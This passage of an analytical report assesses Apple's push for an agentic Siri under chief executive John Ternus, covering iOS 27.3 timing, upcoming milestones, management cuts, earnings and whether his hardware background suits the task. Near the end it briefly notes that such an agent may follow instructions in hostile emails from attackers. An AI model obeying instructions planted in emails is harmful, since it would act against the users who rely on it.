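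Events in December support the earlier date. On 7 December Apple gave developers the release candidate of iOS 27.3, build 24C65 (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates*). Apple intends to ship this version unless testers find a serious fault. Caruana (2026), in *Apple seeds iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 release candidates*, lists more Siri AI actions among its features. The update was not yet public on 8 December, but Hardy (2026), in *Here’s when Apple will launch iOS 27.3*, described the final version as "just days away". That fits The News International's forecast, in *Apple iOS 27.3 update* (2026), of a release in the first half of the month.

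### Dates to watch

A limited agent looks plausible before the end of 2027, perhaps one that watches for a reply and asks before it answers. A full equivalent of a Dot looks unlikely in September, given how much Apple still has to build and how late in the exploration period the reported push came. The following dates would show how Apple is progressing.

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
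| December 2026 | Expected public release of iOS 27.3 | Whether Siri completes tasks with several steps reliably in Apple's apps |
| January to March 2027 | M2 and M3 probably end | Reports of which features survived, and any decision by Rockwell |
| Spring 2027 | App Store expected to accept apps with the new Siri tools | Whether airlines, banks and shops offer Siri useful actions |
| June 2027 | Developer conference and first test version of iOS 28 | Whether Siri can keep a standing task after the conversation ends |
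| September 2027 | Expected release of iOS 28 | Whether the agent is in it, and in which languages and regions |
| October to December 2027 | Updates to iOS 28 | Whether Apple delivers anything it held back in September |

June should be the most informative of these, provided developers can try the feature themselves. They could test Siri AI from the day Apple announced it, and it came out that September, whereas the personalised Siri that Apple presented in 2024, which they could not test, arrived very late. If Apple presents an agentic Siri in June 2027 but leaves it out of the first test version, a release that year would be doubtful.

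## What the push shows about Ternus's priorities as chief executive

Bloomberg reported on 29 September 2026, less than six weeks before the reported push on Siri, that Ternus was considering an overhaul to make Apple faster and leaner. Gurman also reported that story, so the two reports support each other less than reports from different newsrooms would.

### The report of 29 September

KSL's *Apple's Ternus eyes engineering-led overhaul, Bloomberg News reports*, a Reuters summary, describes the main changes as early ideas. Apple would rely less on its spring and autumn launches and release products more often, as they become ready. It would also remove some middle managers to bring engineers closer to the top executives. Ternus reportedly told people inside Apple that it needed to be more experimental to compete in AI. Some insiders think the new release pattern could take years, according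 to TechSpot's *Apple's new CEO wants to move faster, cut jobs* (2026).

Apple had already begun making other changes. Constantin (2026) writes in *Apple’s new CEO cuts managers and budgets, Bloomberg reports* that in the previous two weeks Apple had dismissed programme managers in hardware engineering, including about half a dozen directors. They had a few weeks to find other jobs at Apple before it laid them off. Apple was also holding headcount flat, and had cut marketing and trimmed some budget increases planned for 2027. The company declined to comment.

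The cuts also reached the Siri and AI software teams. Reuters calls them significant and Constantin calls them small, although both summarize the same article. If they are the layoffs that later coverage tied to Siri's older systems, they are easier to reconcile with a push for a faster Siri.

Ternus has reportedly explored using AI to automate employees' work, but Apple had put the largest such plan on hold by late September. Nobody has reported who made that decision. Constantin writes that the plan, which dates from the summer, would have replaced roughly 5,000 AppleCare support staff with AI agents.

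### Hardware under Srouji

Ternus's old job went to Johny Srouji, who had led Apple's chip development. A Wall Street Journal profile by Rolfe Winkler, reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima, reported in April that Srouji was taking over and expanding the role. The German article *Ternus baut Apple um* describes the result as one executive in charge of chips and devices, teams that work more closely together, and fewer layers between hardware engineers and Apple's leadership. It attributes the reorganisation to Ternus, though Cook, who was chief executive until September, must at least have agreed to it.

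In August, Bloomberg reported that Ternus was bringing back Laura Legros, a hardware vice president who had retired in 2022. Apple had not announced the move, which Miller (2026) covered in *John Ternus recruits key Apple hardware VP out of retirement*. Legros was to report directly to Ternus and work across departments. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s incoming CEO Ternus taps retired hardware executive for management team* (2026) says she used to manage product delivery, development schedules and coordination between engineering teams.

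Her background could be useful for an agentic Siri because Apple's software and hardware teams reportedly plan over very different periods, but no report connects her to Siri. She returned shortly before Apple dismissed programme managers, who do similar coordination work. Ternus may want to shift some of this work from the middle of the company to people close to him.

### The first earnings call

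Ternus held his first earnings call on 2 November. *Apple's stock drops as new CEO John Ternus delivers his first earnings* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that revenue for the September quarter rose 12% to $114.48 billion and net income rose from $27.46 billion to $30.71 billion. The shares fell anyway, mainly because of Apple's outlook for its profit margins.

The coverage of the call gives no figure for Apple's spending on AI or research. The closest evidence is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of products and services. Herrera reports that Apple expects a margin of 45% to 46% in the December quarter, down from 47.9% in the September quarter, and that it attributes the drop to memory chip prices and the cost of expanding Siri AI. Tariff refunds had added about one percentage point to the September figure, so without them the fall is about 0.9 to 1.9 points. At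 the September quarter's revenue, that is roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a quarter. Apple did not say how much of this comes from Siri AI, but the memory shortage probably accounts for most of it.

Apple's rivals are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Ternus has announced no plan to match them, and Apple is reportedly holding its headcount flat. He seems to want more speed from roughly the same resources. Rechsteiner writes that Ternus had already argued, as hardware chief, for hiring less and doing more with fewer people, and he reportedly illustrated the point with a slide on staff numbers. That approach may work well where managers are slowing engineers down, but it will help less if Siri's problem is a shortage of people who know how to build agents.

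When analysts asked how Apple would make money from AI, Ternus declined to give plans but offered hardware as an example: "It offers a compelling reason for upgrading or switching." This is only one answer from a single call, but it suggests that he values Siri partly as a way to sell iPhones. An agent could help sell them without being the best available, as long as people could get it only on an Apple device.

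Ternus left some of the questions to Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, and Khan, the chief operating officer. Apple said its chief operating officer would join these calls from now on, which had not happened for years.

### Announced moves and reported moves

*Apple's New CEO John Ternus To Face First Earnings Test* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, lists the products Apple had introduced under Ternus by early November: its first foldable phone, smart home hub and touch-screen laptops. These launches are the most visible events of his tenure, but Apple must have started work on all the products long before September. The table lists them with his other moves and shows whether each suggests that he is breaking with Cook's habits or continuing them.

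| Move | Date in 2026 | Basis | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srouji takes over all hardware engineering | April | News reports; Apple's succession announcement does not mention it | Neither |
| Legros returns | August | Unnamed sources | Neither |
| Foldable phone, home hub and touch-screen laptops | September and October | Apple | Continuity |
| Products launched when ready | 29 September | Unnamed sources, as an early idea | Break |
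| Fewer managers, flat headcount | 29 September | Unnamed sources | Break |
| Chief operating officer joins earnings calls | 2 November | Apple | Neither |
| Pressure on Federighi | 8 November | Unnamed sources | Either |

All the evidence for a break comes from unnamed sources, and Bloomberg reported nearly all of it. The break may still be real, since companies seldom announce that they are cutting managers, but anyone who distrusts Gurman's sources has little other evidence for it.

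### The case for a break with Cook

Before Ternus took office, Bloomberg expected him to bring a change of style. Its profile, *Apple Bets CEO Ternus Will Bring Back Jobs-Era Decisiveness* (2026), appeared the day after the succession announcement. iClarified's summary of that profile, *John Ternus to Bring Jobs Style Decisiveness as Apple CEO* (2026), describes the expected change as a move away from Cook's management by consensus. The Next Web's *Apple is betting John Ternus will bring back Jobs-era decisiveness* adds that people expected him to centralise decisions and move faster on AI. The push reported in November matches these predictions.

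In one example of this style from The Wall Street Journal's profile, Ternus decided that the Mac Mini could get new chips without a major design change and ordered the update. A redesigned case would have meant going through Jony Ive's design department and risking a delay. The profile also says that he prefers to deal directly with the junior staff who know a product best rather than with their managers, a habit that might well lead him to conclude that Apple has too many managers.

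According to *John Ternus krempelt Apple um* (Chris, 2026), a German summary of the September report, Ternus plans to extend the approach he began in hardware to other parts of the company. Pressing Federighi would then be the next step. The aim is similar, but in hardware Apple changed the structure and removed managers, while in software Ternus reportedly told one executive to go faster. Nobody has reported that he has reorganised Federighi's division.

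There is also a problem with treating pressure on Federighi as a break, because Cook had reportedly put him under pressure over AI too.

### The case for continuity

Apple has presented Ternus as continuing Cook's leadership from the start. Its announcement (Apple, 2026) described a long-term succession plan, quoted Ternus's promise to lead with the "values and vision" that had defined the company, and included a photograph of him and Cook dressed almost identically. AppleInsider's *John Ternus enthuses about Apple's future on his first earnings call* (2026) reports that he opened the November call by explaining why he felt good about Apple, much as Cook had done when he took over.

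According to Blake's summary of Steven Levy's profile in Wired, Ternus is not trying to remake Apple, and the board chose him for that reason. Srouji told Levy, "It's not like he's going to come and everything's going to be different." Greg Joswiak, the marketing chief, gave Ternus's innate sense for good products as another reason for the choice. Cook remains available as executive chairman, and Ternus said Cook helps wherever he is asked.

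Levy's sources spoke on the record, which is an advantage over Gurman's. But Joswiak and Srouji are senior Apple executives who were talking about their new boss, so they were unlikely to call him a disrupter. Their remarks are better evidence of how Apple wants people to see the succession than of why the board chose him.

On this reading, almost any new chief executive would have asked the software chief to hurry. Siri was Apple's best-known weakness, and analysts asked about its future six days before Gurman's newsletter. Wheatley wrote that Siri AI seemed stale as soon as it arrived because agents such as Dots and Muse had already overtaken it, although Dots launched two weeks after Siri AI.

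Some of the turnover around Ternus also doesn't show his priorities. tbreak's *Apple's new era begins* (2026) reports that Apple's leadership had been changing for nearly two years before he took over, and the Free Press Journal reports that Gurman expects more senior executives to leave within a few years. Ternus will have to fill those posts whether or not he wants to change the company.

The two readings are largely compatible. If the September report is right, Ternus is departing from Cook in how quickly Apple works and how many people it uses. His approach to AI looks much like Cook's, with models built with Google, privacy as a condition and no large spending on data centres. Pressure on Federighi would be likely under either reading, so the push is not evidence for one over the other.

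### Whether a hardware engineer can fix a software problem

Harry McCracken was guardedly optimistic when he raised this question in Fast Company Middle East's *Apple's new CEO is a hardware guy*, soon after the succession announcement. Several people associated with Apple's software troubles had already left, including Giannandrea and Alan Dye, who had led interface design. Google's Gemini gave Apple access to some of the best AI without the cost of developing it alone. McCracken also argued that Apple is at its best when hardware and software fit together seamlessly, something Ternus must have thought about far more than Cook had.

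The last point is the most persuasive for an agentic Siri, because an agent would depend on the phone's memory and chips, Apple's servers and the operating system. Apple organises itself by function, so no manager below the chief executive controls all of these. Ternus has run one of the largest functions and, as chief executive, can make the heads of the others agree on a plan.

McCracken's history of Apple's software also provides a case against Ternus. Apple Maps launched in 2012 with such poor directions that the software chief, Scott Forstall, left within weeks. Cook then put Ive in charge of how the software looked, which mostly changed its appearance. In 2018 he hired Giannandrea to lead AI, and Siri still fell behind. Like Ternus, Cook was not a software specialist, and he changed the people in charge more than once without solving the problem.

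If a supplier says that a hinge needs another three months, Ternus has the experience to judge whether the difficulty is real. He has much less experience to draw on if Federighi says that an agent still follows instructions in too many hostile emails. Ternus can look at the test results, but he depends on Federighi, the person he is pressing, to judge how many are too many.

Ternus's experience with quality may not carry over well to an agentic Siri. *Three Narratives from the John Ternus Executive Profile* (Hurley, 2026) points out that Apple's official profile of him emphasises reliability and durability. Engineers can drop a phone thousands of times to learn how often it breaks, but an agent has to deal with emails that nobody has written yet, including some from attackers who will change their methods once the old ones stop working.

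Ternus's record also shows more refinement than invention. MacRumors' *Ternus to Bring Jobs-Era Decisiveness Back to Apple* (2026) says he apparently opposed both the Vision Pro and Apple's abandoned car project. Both judgments look sound now, but they were against building something new. Matthew Rogers, a former Apple engineer quoted by Fortune's Ruth Umoh, said Apple is the best in the world at iterating and that innovation is a different skill. An agentic Siri would need both skills, because Apple already has an assistant to extend but has never shipped software that acts on its own for days.

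Ternus's background seems a manageable handicap, because he doesn't have to design the agent himself. He does need someone other than Federighi who can tell him whether the work is on schedule. Rockwell could do that, which is another reason his possible departure matters.

### The iPadOS episode

One earlier account describes Ternus asking Federighi for a large change. According to The Next Web's *John Ternus built Apple’s hardware for 24 years*, which draws on Bloomberg, Ternus saw that software designed for a phone was wasting the iPad's larger screen and faster processor, so he personally lobbied Federighi for a separate operating system. Apple introduced iPadOS in 2019, when Ternus was a vice president and had no authority over Federighi.

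Federighi reportedly turned down Rockwell's plea for more AI in the iPhone's software, yet he agreed to Ternus's request. This counts against the picture of him as someone who simply outlasts his colleagues in an argument. He may have responded differently because Apple built iPadOS on top of iOS and his engineers already knew how to make that kind of software, whereas Rockwell was asking him to rely on a technology he reportedly considered too unpredictable.

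An agentic Siri resembles Rockwell's request more than Ternus's iPad request, so Ternus's earlier success is only modestly encouraging. He now has the authority to insist on it, which he lacked in 2019, but that won't make a language model more predictable. His iPad argument seems to have worked because he could point to a specific product that the software was holding back. He could argue similarly for Siri by choosing a specific task, such as following up on a refund, and asking what Siri would need to do it safely.
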